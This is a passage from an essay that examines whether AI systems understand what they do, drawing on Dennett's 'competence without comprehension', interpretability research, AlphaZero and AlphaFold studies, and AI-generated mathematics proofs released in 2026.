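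In their boldest claim, Beckmann and Queloz argue that the modular addition circuit meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding, including the abilities on which Hills bases her account. The circuit does apply one principle to new cases. But it can't follow an explanation, give one, or use addition to work out what time it will be in nine hours, so it has only a small part of what Hills requires.

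A large language model can do all these things, though it may use different parts of itself for each. Claude could add 36 and 59 and explain carrying, but its explanation didn't describe how it had added them. This needn't matter to someone who defines understanding by abilities, as long as both abilities are reliable, but it is a serious gap for someone who thinks an explanation should express the understanding behind the answer.

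A model may have a top-tier mechanism and still not rely on it. Beckmann and Queloz describe models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and differ greatly in quality. When Claude completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path raises the probability of sports in general while another connects Jordan with basketball. These paths agree, but parallel paths can also conflict. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. The model is therefore less likely to accept a valid argument with implausible content, such as that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions.

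People make the same kind of mistake. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which both people and language models reason better when the logical conclusion is also believable. Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use shortcuts too, but think people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They support this with philosophers' accounts and a remark by Einstein about the aim of science, which are better evidence of what understanding is like at its best than of how most people do sums. They also say models are worse at discovering a new principle during a task than at applying one from training. They based this on the ARC puzzles, on which models have since improved a great deal.

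Their practical point is more convincing. A right answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it, so "Does the model understand addition?" may have no single answer. It can be more useful to ask which mechanism produces the answer to a given problem, and how often a worse one overrides a better one.

### How much researchers can see

Researchers can answer that question for only a small part of what large models do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) judge in *Understanding Large Language Models* that current methods are still far from explaining all the behaviour and capabilities of LLMs. The most complete explanations are of networks like the one for modular addition, which has one layer and performs one task. A network's ability to track an Othello board doesn't guarantee that a model can track a war or an economy, because the board has only 64 squares, each with three possible states, and no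 hidden information.

In larger models, researchers have explained particular behaviours. Anthropic's tracing method works on one prompt at a time, though its researchers have also found a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku that determines when to start a new line by comparing the number of characters so far with the line length. These are real mechanisms in a widely used model, but researchers tend to publish the cases they can explain, which may be tidier than the rest.

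The tools can also give misleading results. A model seems to store more features than it has units by letting them overlap, so researchers often separate them with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. The Golden Gate Bridge feature was found this way. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that autoencoders can split one feature into several or pick up statistical artefacts. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues obtained interpretable features from transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. Researchers therefore need to show what the model does with a feature, as well as that the feature makes sense to a person.

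Probes have a similar weakness. Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a model takes a statement to be true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. They had apparently learned to recognise something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements.

Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) raise a more general objection in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*. To make a network intelligible, researchers replace it with something simpler, such as a set of features or a circuit diagram. They may then mistake concepts they introduced themselves for the model's own. In the Othello work, the results depended on which concepts the researchers chose, since linear probes failed for "black" and "white" but succeeded for "mine" and "yours".

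Interventions provide a partial answer. Whatever we call the state that Li and colleagues changed, the change led the network to make moves that were legal on a different board. A purely invented concept would be unlikely to have such a specific effect. Pafla and colleagues are also mainly concerned with whether explanations help a system's users, which is a separate question from whether the system understands.

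Their objection is stronger when a search finds nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers have to decide in advance what to probe for. They looked for forces and ellipses because physicists already had those ideas. If a network predicted orbits using a regularity that no physicist had described, their probes would have missed it.

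## What Dennett meant by "competence without comprehension"

Daniel Dennett argued that brains consist of parts that understand nothing, and yet people understand things. The phrase "competence without comprehension" belongs to that argument, so it is an odd choice for anyone who thinks machines lack an ingredient that people have. Dennett spent much of his career opposing the inference that a system doesn't understand because its parts don't. A sceptic might draw that inference about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which consists entirely of such parts. When it adds 36 and 59, for example, one path estimates the sum and another works out the last digit, but neither path understands addition.

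### Darwin's critic and Turing's clerks

In 1868 Robert MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that the theory of evolution put "Absolute Ignorance" in place of a wise creator. The theory implied, he wrote, that to make "a perfect and beautiful machine", "it is not requisite to know how to ...". In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, Dennett (2009) accepts this as a fair summary of the theory. Natural selection produced hearts and eyes, though nothing in the process understood pumps or optics.

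Dennett finds the same reversal in Alan Turing's work of 1936. Computers were then people who did calculations for a living, many of them with degrees in mathematics. Turing broke their work down into steps so small that none required any mathematics. For example, it is hard to tell at a glance whether 99999999999 and 9999999999 are the same number, but anyone can cross off one digit from each at a time and see whether both run out together. A machine that performs such steps in the right order will calculate perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is.

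In his 2012 Atlantic essay *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett suggests that modern education has the motto "Comprehend in order to be competent." He thinks this is almost always good advice for people, but that it is a mistake to treat it as a general law and assume that every impressive ability must come from somebody's understanding. He suspects that this mistake explains much of the resistance to both evolution and artificial intelligence.

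### Reasons that nobody has

Dennett also compared termite mounds with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's basilica in Barcelona. The two can look remarkably alike, but Gaudí planned his building in advance, while the mound has "no architect termite", as Dennett wrote in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (quoted in Tufts Now's *Why Are There Minds*, 2017).

There can be good reasons for the way an animal builds even if the animal doesn't know them. The larva of the caddis fly makes a sieve that catches food much as a lobster trap catches lobsters. The reasons for the trap's design may appear in a patent application, but nobody, including the larva, had the reasons for the sieve's design in mind. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. A cuckoo chick that pushes the other eggs out of the nest benefits from one because it gets more food, but it doesn't know why it pushes.

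Claude's method of addition has a free-floating rationale too, since a close enough estimate of a sum and its last digit together determine the sum. Training produced this method because it lowered the loss, much as natural selection produced the sieve. Claude may be able to explain the principle when asked, but the researchers' trace doesn't show that it represents the principle when it adds.

In one sense, then, a person comprehends and a termite doesn't, because the person has the reasons and the termite only acts in line with them. But *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* points out that the comparison with Gaudí creates a puzzle, because Dennett also likened the brain to a termite colony. Gaudí's neurons knew nothing about churches, so if parts that understand nothing could never add up to something that understands, Gaudí couldn't have understood his own plans.

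### Comprehension by degrees

Dennett's solution is that comprehension comes in degrees and is made up of competences. In the Atlantic essay he uses the word "sorta" for the lower degrees. A computer's processor sorta understands an instruction to add two numbers, because it reliably adds them and puts the sum in the right place. A chess program made of billions of such operations sorta understands that its queen is in danger. People are on the same scale. A small child sorta understands her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor", and Dennett says he himself sorta understands E = mc².

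His argument for this runs roughly as follows:

1. Living cells consist of parts that are not alive, such as proteins that carry loads or proofread copies of DNA.
2. Such parts can be put together to produce every other ability that life requires, and evolution did this gradually. There was no first mammal, only animals that were more and more like mammals.
3. We have no good reason to think that comprehension is the one exception.
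4. So we should expect intermediate cases and no sharp line above which true comprehension begins.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is an argument from precedent. Dennett calls those who reject this step "mind creationists" and counts John Searle among them. The label is unfair to Searle. His Chinese room argument holds that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and past successes in biology don't show where that argument goes wrong. They do count against the view that parts without understanding can't produce it, since neurons then couldn't produce it any more than transistors could.

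Dennett thought that understanding could also grow out of use. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018) he rejects the idea that people can't really use words until they understand what they mean. Children use words first, then notice that they are using them, and gradually adjust their meanings to match other people's. He was writing about children and human evolution, but the same reasoning removes one objection to language models, that a system which starts by imitating text could never come to understand.

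In the 2009 paper, Dennett applies this to machines. He writes that we may insist on calling what they do competence without comprehension, but as the competence grows, the claim that it involves no comprehension at all sounds "less and less persuasive". In 2012 he thought robots had not yet reached "real" understanding but were getting closer. He therefore used "competence without comprehension" to describe a starting point from which comprehension can develop.

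### When to credit comprehension

The 2017 book has a stricter rule that we shouldn't credit an animal with comprehension if competence is enough to explain what we observe. Clatterbuck (2018) quotes and examines this rule in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, and takes Dennett to conclude that genuine comprehension is uniquely human. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a scale that includes processors and small children.

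Taken literally, the rule would also stop us from attributing comprehension to people. If comprehension is made of competences, then a complete list of Einstein's competences would explain everything he did, and we would never need to mention his comprehension. Dennett's reply to Clatterbuck suggests a better reading. He recommends treating a lack of *human-level* comprehension as the null hypothesis, the assumption that researchers keep until the evidence counts against it, and he adds that comprehension is "partial and variable, even in our own species". On this reading, researchers should try simpler explanations first, without assuming that those explanations will be enough. The 2009 paper warns that people underestimate animals about as often as they overestimate them.

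Dennett also described four kinds of creature, each with a better way of solving problems than the one before:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed responses, which natural selection built into them.
- Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try things out and repeat whatever brings a reward.
- Popperian creatures, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, have an inner model of their surroundings and test an action there before risking it in the world.
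- Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also have language and other tools that their culture has developed. They can think about their own models and ask which one to use.

He called these creatures caricatures and expected real animals to fall between them. For example, rats can learn to avoid a dangerous food after a single bad experience, as if they had updated a model of the world. But the learning is tied to smell, so an experimenter can easily trick them. Dennett describes this as a simple substitute for a model that involves more comprehension.

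Even a Popperian creature needn't comprehend its own model. Clatterbuck asks how it could then choose between actions it has tested only in that model, since it hasn't yet seen their results in the world and there is nobody inside it to judge them. Dennett suggests in reply that each option arouses an immediate good or bad feeling, and that these feelings rank the options. Whether or not this works, the ladder sets a higher standard than the causal-model account of understanding, because a creature that has a model of how things depend on one another is only on the third rung, and thinking about the model belongs to the fourth.

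Language models don't fit neatly on any rung. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, compares them to a penthouse without the lower floors, because they have the machinery of explicit reasoning but none of the needs and basic skills that an animal would use it for. He credits the philosopher Anna Strasser with observing that a model is like a Skinnerian creature during training and a Darwinian one afterwards, when its weights no longer change. But a model with fixed weights can still adapt its responses. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, it can work out the rules from what happens and use them a few moves later.

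### What Dennett said about language models

Dennett died in April 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared. His best-known comment on the new systems was an essay for The Atlantic in May 2023, "The Problem with Counterfeit People". In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) calls the essay alarmist and notes how harshly Dennett treats the leading AI companies in it. In an interview with The Spectator, Dennett answered the idea of a conscious machine enslaving humanity with "Yawn!" He worried instead about how easy it had become to make convincing fakes of people.

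Dennett's description of chatbots as counterfeit people doesn't settle whether the models understand. A forged banknote is a forgery because someone passes it off as real money, and a chatbot could likewise be a counterfeit person while understanding a good deal. Frankish offers more direct evidence of what Dennett thought. Citing Dennett's 2023 memoir, he reports that Dennett approved of his account of LLMs, though Dennett died before seeing the final version.

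### The intentional stance

Frankish bases his account on Dennett's idea that there are three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the thing will work as it was designed or evolved to, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the intentional stance, we treat it as an agent, assume it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have, and expect it to act rationally on them. People play against a chess program this way. They can't follow its circuits, but they can assume that it wants to keep its queen and has noticed the threat from a bishop.

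For Dennett, a system really has beliefs if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well and the other stances can't do so in practice. We should also attribute no more to it than the predictions require. A thermostat may count as a very simple believer, but it can't have beliefs about rooms or boilers, because it can't distinguish them from anything else.

Frankish tested this on ChatGPT 3.5 by asking about the novelist Balzac. The model answered that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and that he wasn't in Rome on his wedding day. It also said that Sally, whose favourite author is Balzac, should go to Berdychiv if she wants to see where he was married. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted all these answers without crediting the model with a belief about where the wedding took place. In another trial it put the wedding in Paris, so the belief was not very stable.

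Desires are harder to attribute to an LLM. An animal wants water because it needs water, but Frankish can find nothing an LLM needs that it could get by informing or warning anyone. He attributes a single desire to it, to play "the chat game", in which a player has to produce the replies a cooperative speaker would give. He also compares its beliefs to what Dennett called opinions. For example, someone may be ready to assert that quarks have half-integer spin, and so do well in a quiz, with only the vaguest idea of what a quark is. Frankish calls this "linguistic competence with limited comprehension".

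Bram van Dijk and colleagues, in *Large Language Models*, draw a more relaxed conclusion from Dennett. They argue that we can't observe understanding in people or machines, and that we attribute it because doing so is useful. When we see someone running towards a bus stop, for example, we assume she wants to catch the bus. Talking about what a model knows or expects helps users phrase requests and make sense of errors. Scientists have other purposes and may reasonably avoid such talk, for example because it fits poorly with research on the brain.

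On their view, whether to attribute understanding to a system depends on the attribution's value to us, not on whether the system actually understands. Dennett was more of a realist, and held that an interpreter who predicts well has picked up a real pattern in the behaviour. His version is more useful for settling disputes because it allows an attribution to be wrong. If we credit a model with understanding something and it then does what nobody who understood would do, we have to withdraw or narrow the attribution, however convenient it was.

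### Three uses of the phrase, and four findings

People who apply "competence without comprehension" to language models may therefore mean any of three things:

- The models have no comprehension at all. Murray Shanahan came close to this in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), where he stressed that every question to an LLM is really a question about how a piece of text is likely to continue.
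- They have partial comprehension, which falls well short of a person's.
- Treating them as agents that understand is not the best way to predict them. This is a claim about which stance to take.

Four findings about networks help to separate these.

Anyone who thought BERT was following the arguments in the argument task would have expected it to change its answer when researchers reversed the claim. The design-stance description, that BERT relied on words such as "not", predicted the results much better. BERT resembled the rat that relies on smell. One could still credit BERT with a trace of comprehension, but nothing in its performance on that task requires it, so the first use fits here.

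Potemkin failures are less clear-cut. Models that could define a concept often failed to produce or repair an example of it, but they succeeded more often than not. A total lack of comprehension doesn't explain those successes, since someone who had only memorised the definition of a haiku couldn't write one. The natural attribution from the intentional stance, that GPT-4o believes alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, is too generous. A speaker with that belief should be able to finish such a poem, and GPT-4o couldn't. It would have been safer to credit it with an opinion, in the sense of a readiness to assert the right sentence.

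This is also a problem for Frankish's suspicion that our predictions will be the same whether we attribute to a chatbot beliefs about the world or beliefs about which sentences to produce. If GPT-4o had a belief about rhyme, we would expect it to be able to finish a poem, but if it had only a belief about which sentence defines ABAB, we would expect just a definition. Its behavior was closer to the second prediction.

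The intentional stance succeeds with the Othello network. After researchers changed a disc in the network's internal board, they could no longer predict what it would do from the list of moves, but they could by supposing that it took that disc to be its own. The internal board is more competence in Dennett's sense, but so is anything a neuroscientist might find in a brain. A sceptic who dismisses the board as mere competence would therefore have to rule out comprehension in people too. The network's comprehension is still very partial. It keeps track of the discs, but it can't tell anyone why a move is legal, and nobody has shown that it can use its board to try out a move in advance, as a Popperian creature would.

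Addition shows a limit of the intentional stance. If we assume that Claude understands addition, we will correctly predict that it answers 95 and that it gives the schoolbook explanation when asked. But we won't predict that the explanation describes a method it didn't use, or what kinds of mistake to expect with longer numbers, because the stance leaves out inner workings. To predict these, we need to know the mechanism, which means going back to the design stance. Claude comprehends more of addition than a pocket calculator does, since it can also explain carrying and recognise when a problem calls for a sum, but its abilities are less closely connected than we would expect in a good pupil.

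Partial comprehension fits this evidence best, but the term is nearly uninformative without details, because almost any result short of perfection counts as partial. A useful description specifies which competences a model has, which it lacks and how they depend on one another. For instance, GPT-4o could define a rhyme scheme but not reliably follow it. Researchers can then use the intentional stance as a test by attributing a particular piece of understanding to a model, working out what else the model should be able to do, and checking whether it can.

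### Comprehension without competence

Some critics have reversed the phrase. *Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) argues that LLMs often state a correct principle but fail to apply it reliably. The paper attributes this to how the models compute, not to missing knowledge, and calls it a "computational split-brain syndrome" in which the pathways for instruction and action are dissociated.

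The reversed slogan, "comprehension without competence", describes some results well. For example, when reasoning models were given ConceptARC puzzles as images, they stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Similarly, a tennis coach with bad knees knows how to hit a backhand, and her failure to hit one is no evidence that she doesn't.

The slogan describes Potemkin failures less well. A model that can recite the rule for an ABAB rhyme scheme but can't tell that a line breaks it probably doesn't comprehend the rule. (GPT-4o was a mixed case, since it recognised afterwards that its words didn't rhyme.) The slogan treats stating a principle as comprehension and applying it as mere execution, but being able to apply a principle is a large part of grasping it. In Dennett's terms, stating and applying a principle are both competences, so "one competence without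 the other" would be more accurate.

Zhang also regards the gap as a limit of the models' architecture, which is a much stronger claim than that the gap exists. Models have since improved greatly at mathematics, which suggests that at least some of the failures came from how developers trained and ran the models of the time. A model that states a rule correctly but applies it wrongly one time in ten may simply be unreliable, as GPT-5.4 was when researchers gave it the same kind of puzzle several times.

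### Whether Dennett would have had to choose

Mitchell and Krakauer present "competence without comprehension" and "a new, nonhuman form of understanding" as alternatives, which they are if the first means no comprehension at all. But Dennett's scale measures how much comprehension a system has, while "nonhuman" describes what kind it is. A child's grasp of "Daddy is a doctor" is slight and entirely human. A machine's grasp of something could be nonhuman whether it is slight or extensive.

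Dennett's rule of attribution puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a system understands. AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well, which so far shows only competence. To show that it comprehends anything about proteins, someone would have to find it doing something that its skill at prediction doesn't explain. On his ladder, the clearest evidence would be that a system has the reasons for what it does, meaning that it can examine its own method, notice where the method is likely to fail, and change it.

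## Whether there is a nonhuman form of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer expect different kinds of intelligence to suit different problems, much as species suit different environments. Large statistical models should do better on problems that require enormous amounts of recorded knowledge and where performance matters most, while people should do better where knowledge is limited but the causal mechanisms are strong. Scientists would then have to find out how each kind of understanding works, where it fails and how to combine it with the others.

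"The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models" borrows Shanahan's phrase "exotic, mind-like entities" for systems that may have a nonhuman form of understanding. Its examples are AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Both seem to have an "alien" intuition for their subjects. But neither is a language model, and AlphaZero learns from the results of its own moves, while a language model in pretraining learns only from what others have written. If AlphaZero understands chess, then nonhuman understanding is possible, but it doesn't follow that any LLM has it.

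Mitchell and Krakauer also draw a parallel with quantum mechanics, which critics have long said provides an effective way to calculate without conceptual understanding. Physicists can calculate how likely an atom is to emit light of a certain colour, but they still disagree about what the atom is doing before anyone measures it. The parallel gives sceptics little support, because physicists can also apply the equations to a material nobody has made, work out what would change if electrons were heavier, and teach all this to students. If a language model could do as much with its correlations, the objection that it only calculates would be weak.

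### Krakauer on prediction and understanding

In a passage from his 2020 Aeon essay "At the limits of thought", quoted by Mind Matters (2020), Krakauer attributes stories, theories and explanations to the human mind, and astonishing but opaque predictions to machines. According to a summary by the Santa Fe Institute (2020), he argued that telescopes and mathematical models had once deepened our understanding, whereas neural networks often predict things without anyone being able to explain how. He hoped that future knowledge would combine the two. This account considers only whether people understand, and the 2023 paper adds the possibility that the machine has an understanding of its own.

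Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) are less generous in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. They say that something has emerged in a system when its parts have organised themselves so that a much shorter description predicts what the system will do, as when engineers treat water as a fluid without following its molecules. For emergent intelligence, in their view, the system must also use such short descriptions itself to solve a broad range of problems. A calculator has many efficient procedures but can't turn one into another, whereas a physicist who knows that gravity weakens with the square of the distance can apply the same idea to electric charge and sound.

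The 2025 paper describes human intelligence as doing "more with less" and argues that LLMs have at best shown emergent capabilities. It predicts that LLMs and their "cognitively alien relatives", such as programs that solve large logic puzzles, will be extremely useful for problems that need brute force. The paper therefore keeps the idea that LLMs may be alien in kind, but applies it to capability rather than understanding.

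Some of their reasons are better than others. They say there is only weak evidence that the Othello network uses its internal board to predict legal moves, which is hard to reconcile with experiments in which researchers changed that board and the predictions changed to match. They also include speed and low energy use in their definition of intelligence. That may be reasonable for intelligence, but a student who needs a week to follow a proof can understand it as well as one who needs an hour. Their points about compression, generalisation and teaching are more useful because researchers can turn them into tests.

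### Four conditions

Four things would separate a system that understands a subject from one that only predicts it well:

- Transfer. The system can use what it has learned on problems unlike those it learned from.
- Compression. It relies on something much shorter than a list of cases.
- What-if answers. It can predict what happens when someone changes the thing, including changes that never occurred in its training.
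- Teaching. Another learner can acquire what the system has learned and use it in new cases.

The third comes from the causal account of understanding, and the others overlap with what Krakauer and colleagues ask for. None of them requires a body or human concepts, so a nonhuman system could meet all four. A system can also meet them to different degrees, as people do. For example, the cook with forty years of experience using kettles would do badly at teaching.

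The four conditions work best together. Ptolemy's system of circles meets three of them. It is far shorter than a list of planetary positions, the same scheme works for one planet after another, and astronomers taught it for more than a thousand years. It fails only on what-if questions, such as what would happen if the Sun were heavier. Quantum mechanics meets all four conditions, so whatever its critics find missing must be something else, perhaps a picture of what is going on.

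Krakauer and colleagues point out that people teach mathematics by drawing a few figures or saying a few words, not by sharing the strengths of the connections in their brains. In an experiment they describe, monkeys and people learned by trial and error which symbols went together in each of two hidden contexts, and a pattern of activity representing the context developed in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. People could also acquire this pattern within minutes from spoken instructions. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has yet demonstrated anything like this in an LLM. An LLM can follow a new rule after reading one sentence about it, but to make the comparison, researchers would have to check whether the sentence produces the same internal pattern as a long series of examples.

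A system that met the four conditions would have a good claim to understanding, but this would be a *nonhuman* form of understanding only if the system met them by means that people don't use. Using nonhuman means is not in itself evidence of understanding. For example, Claude's rule for a ConceptARC puzzle, which was to pick the colour with the second smallest number, was nonhuman but also a shortcut.

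### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that tested whether people can learn something new from how a machine represents a subject. The researchers looked inside AlphaZero for chess concepts that people didn't have and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and future champion Dommaraju Gukesh.

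AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues found their concepts in four steps:

1. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero from different points in its training preferred different moves. The stronger version would be expected to score 68% against the weaker, so these positions probably involved ideas that AlphaZero had learned late.
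2. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a direction v in the network's activity that told them apart. At each step t, the activity z had to satisfy v · z(chosen, t) ≥ v · z(worse, t). For concepts that AlphaZero was trying to avoid, they reversed the inequality. Among the directions that worked, they took the one whose numbers had the smallest total size, to leave out anything irrelevant.
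3. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves, studied positions that illustrated the concept and then had to find AlphaZero's moves in new ones. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct v more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

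Fewer than 2% of the candidates remained (0.024 × 0.729 ≈ 0.017). Each grandmaster then received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried four new puzzles for each concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published scores are percentages, but we can work out the number of puzzles from the design.

| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right afterwards |
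|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

One of the concepts involved restricting the opponent while improving one's own pieces. In one puzzle based on it, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which in one continuation made it worth sacrificing White's queen without any immediate gain. The grandmaster agreed afterwards that provoking the pawn move was clever. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles for this concept and two in the next four.

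The improvement is encouraging, but the study is small. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle, and the first player accounts for nearly half of the total gain. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the players may have learned AlphaZero's general style of play instead of particular concepts, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The experiment with the student network did include this comparison, and relevant positions helped the network much more than random ones. One grandmaster also found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle about playing for space but missed its move in a later puzzle on the same concept.

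AlphaZero does fairly well on the four conditions within chess. The student network's play also improved on random positions, though by less, so what it learned transferred to some extent. A concept represented by a single direction in the network is compact. AlphaZero also calculates what would happen after a great many moves, but its programmers gave it the rules this requires. It never explained a concept. The researchers found the concepts and the grandmasters put them into words, much as a biologist might learn about hydrodynamics by studying a fish. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AlphaZero contains something people can understand than that AlphaZero understands it.

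The new concepts weren't very alien either. Schut and colleagues found links between them and familiar concepts such as space, and suggest that AlphaZero mainly weighs familiar considerations differently. It gives less weight to the value of its pieces and more to how active they are, and it readily switches from one side of the board to the other. But their method would have missed stranger ideas, because they looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction and rejected any that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples.

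### Where superhuman programs fail

In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that superhuman Go programs, which learned by playing against themselves, can lose to odd strategies that a strong amateur can learn and use without a computer's help. A program can therefore outplay everyone in ordinary games and still miss something that a much weaker player can exploit.

People fall for tricks too, and a grandmaster who loses to an unfamiliar opening trap still understands chess. But someone can explain the trap to her in a minute, and she will avoid it in the next game. Nobody can warn a program of this kind in words, so its developers have to change it or train it further. It falls short on transfer because its skill doesn't carry over to the odd positions, and on teaching because it can't be taught as a person can.

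AlphaFold is weak at answering what-if questions. It works partly by comparing a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Two positions that tend to mutate together probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often requires a compensating change in the other. This correlation has a physical cause, but a program can use it without representing the forces that hold the protein together. *AlphaInterp*, a study of AlphaFold 3's inner workings, argues that if AlphaFold has learned the physical principles, the tools biologists have built on it should also work for unfamiliar proteins, but if it mainly matches patterns from its training examples, those tools may all fail in the same cases.

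Researchers can test whether a model relies on physics or familiarity by changing a protein so that the two lead to different predictions. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* does this for co-folding models, including AlphaFold 3, which predict a protein's shape together with that of a ligand, a smaller molecule such as a drug that binds to it. The ligand usually sits in a pocket whose shape and electric charges suit it. The researchers altered the pocket or the ligand so that binding there became clearly unfavourable. The models still tended to put the ligand in the pocket, though in some cases they shifted it somewhat.

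The models still placed the ligand in a pocket that had been filled in. The test is harsh because they learn mostly from structures in which the ligand did bind, and they have to put it somewhere, but they could have put it outside the pocket. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* describes a related fault, in which predicted shapes stay the same when they should physically change. It adds that the models' confidence in their predictions can be misleading.

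Buckner suggested that we could accept an unfamiliar pattern in AlphaFold as real if biologists could alter it to get the structure they wanted. The failed predictions don't rule out that AlphaFold has found such patterns, but they show that its accuracy on natural proteins is poor evidence that it grasps physics. Noema's *The Death Of The Scientist* adds that AlphaFold doesn't describe how a protein folds, and that it would need more data to handle proteins made from the hundreds of amino acids found in meteorites. AlphaFold may be the more alien of Mitchell and Krakauer's two examples, but it has the weaker claim to understanding.

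### Proofs that few people can follow

In 2026, AI systems began producing research mathematics faster than mathematicians could read it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased language model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used about three hours of computation per result.

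To learn about the model's understanding from these proofs, a reader first has to know which are right. Some come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

| Result announced in 2026 | State of checking |
|---|---|
| Ten long-standing problems (August) | Complete Lean proofs, with no steps left open |
| Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations for fluids (September) | A Lean proof exists, but it doesn't correspond to the written one |
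| 372 groups of results (October) | About 42% of the main results have Lean versions; OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 |
| Special case of the Hodge conjecture, in geometry (October, same release) | Still unverified in late November |
| Yang–Mills theory, that it exists mathematically (October) | OpenAI has not released the 1,147-page proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, on prime numbers (November) | Reportedly verified, but only at second hand |

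The first row comes from Quartz (2026), and the 42% figure from Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The three withdrawn manuscripts depended on one sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, OpenAI published about half the results without full verification. The Riemann proof came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who said he had found it with AI. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, adds another Russian newspaper's claim that researchers have since verified it.

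Even a complete Lean proof establishes only the theorem as stated in the code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the written and Lean versions of the Navier–Stokes proof differ. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the written proof doesn't describe the one the computer checked.

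The best evidence of transfer is in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), where the mathematician Roman Sauer reports finding a trick of his own in the model's solutions to two problems that he says could hardly be further apart. The trick, which he has used several times, replaces a curved space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. Krakauer and colleagues had contrasted a gifted mathematician, who uses a few ideas to explain many things, with a vast collection of calculators. Using one idea on two very different problems is what they expected of the mathematician. The model could have learned the trick from Sauer's papers, but human mathematicians also learn most of their tricks from other people.

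One case can't show how often this happens, and outsiders can't yet repeat it. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that claims about a single agent solving such problems in one attempt should count as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others replicate the results. More information about the problems the model failed to solve would also help. OpenAI published the results it considered significant, so dividing 372 groups by 4,000 problems doesn't give the model's success rate.

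The model does worst at teaching. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article by Melissa Lee, who says a senior colleague tried to read the manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. He found it so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if he had been reviewing it for a journal. The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the Financial Times that the Hodge result had simplified his own work, but that he wasn't sure anyone understood the proof even now.

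Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said in the same report that mathematicians need to know why something is true as well as that it is true. She also called the claimed Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it builds on structures that people created. Her remark and Sauer's suggest that the proofs may be hard to read simply because they are badly written. OpenAI has promised better explanations and citations, and a person edited its manuscript on a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis to make it readable. If editors can turn the other manuscripts into proofs that specialists can follow, the ideas in them weren't beyond human understanding.

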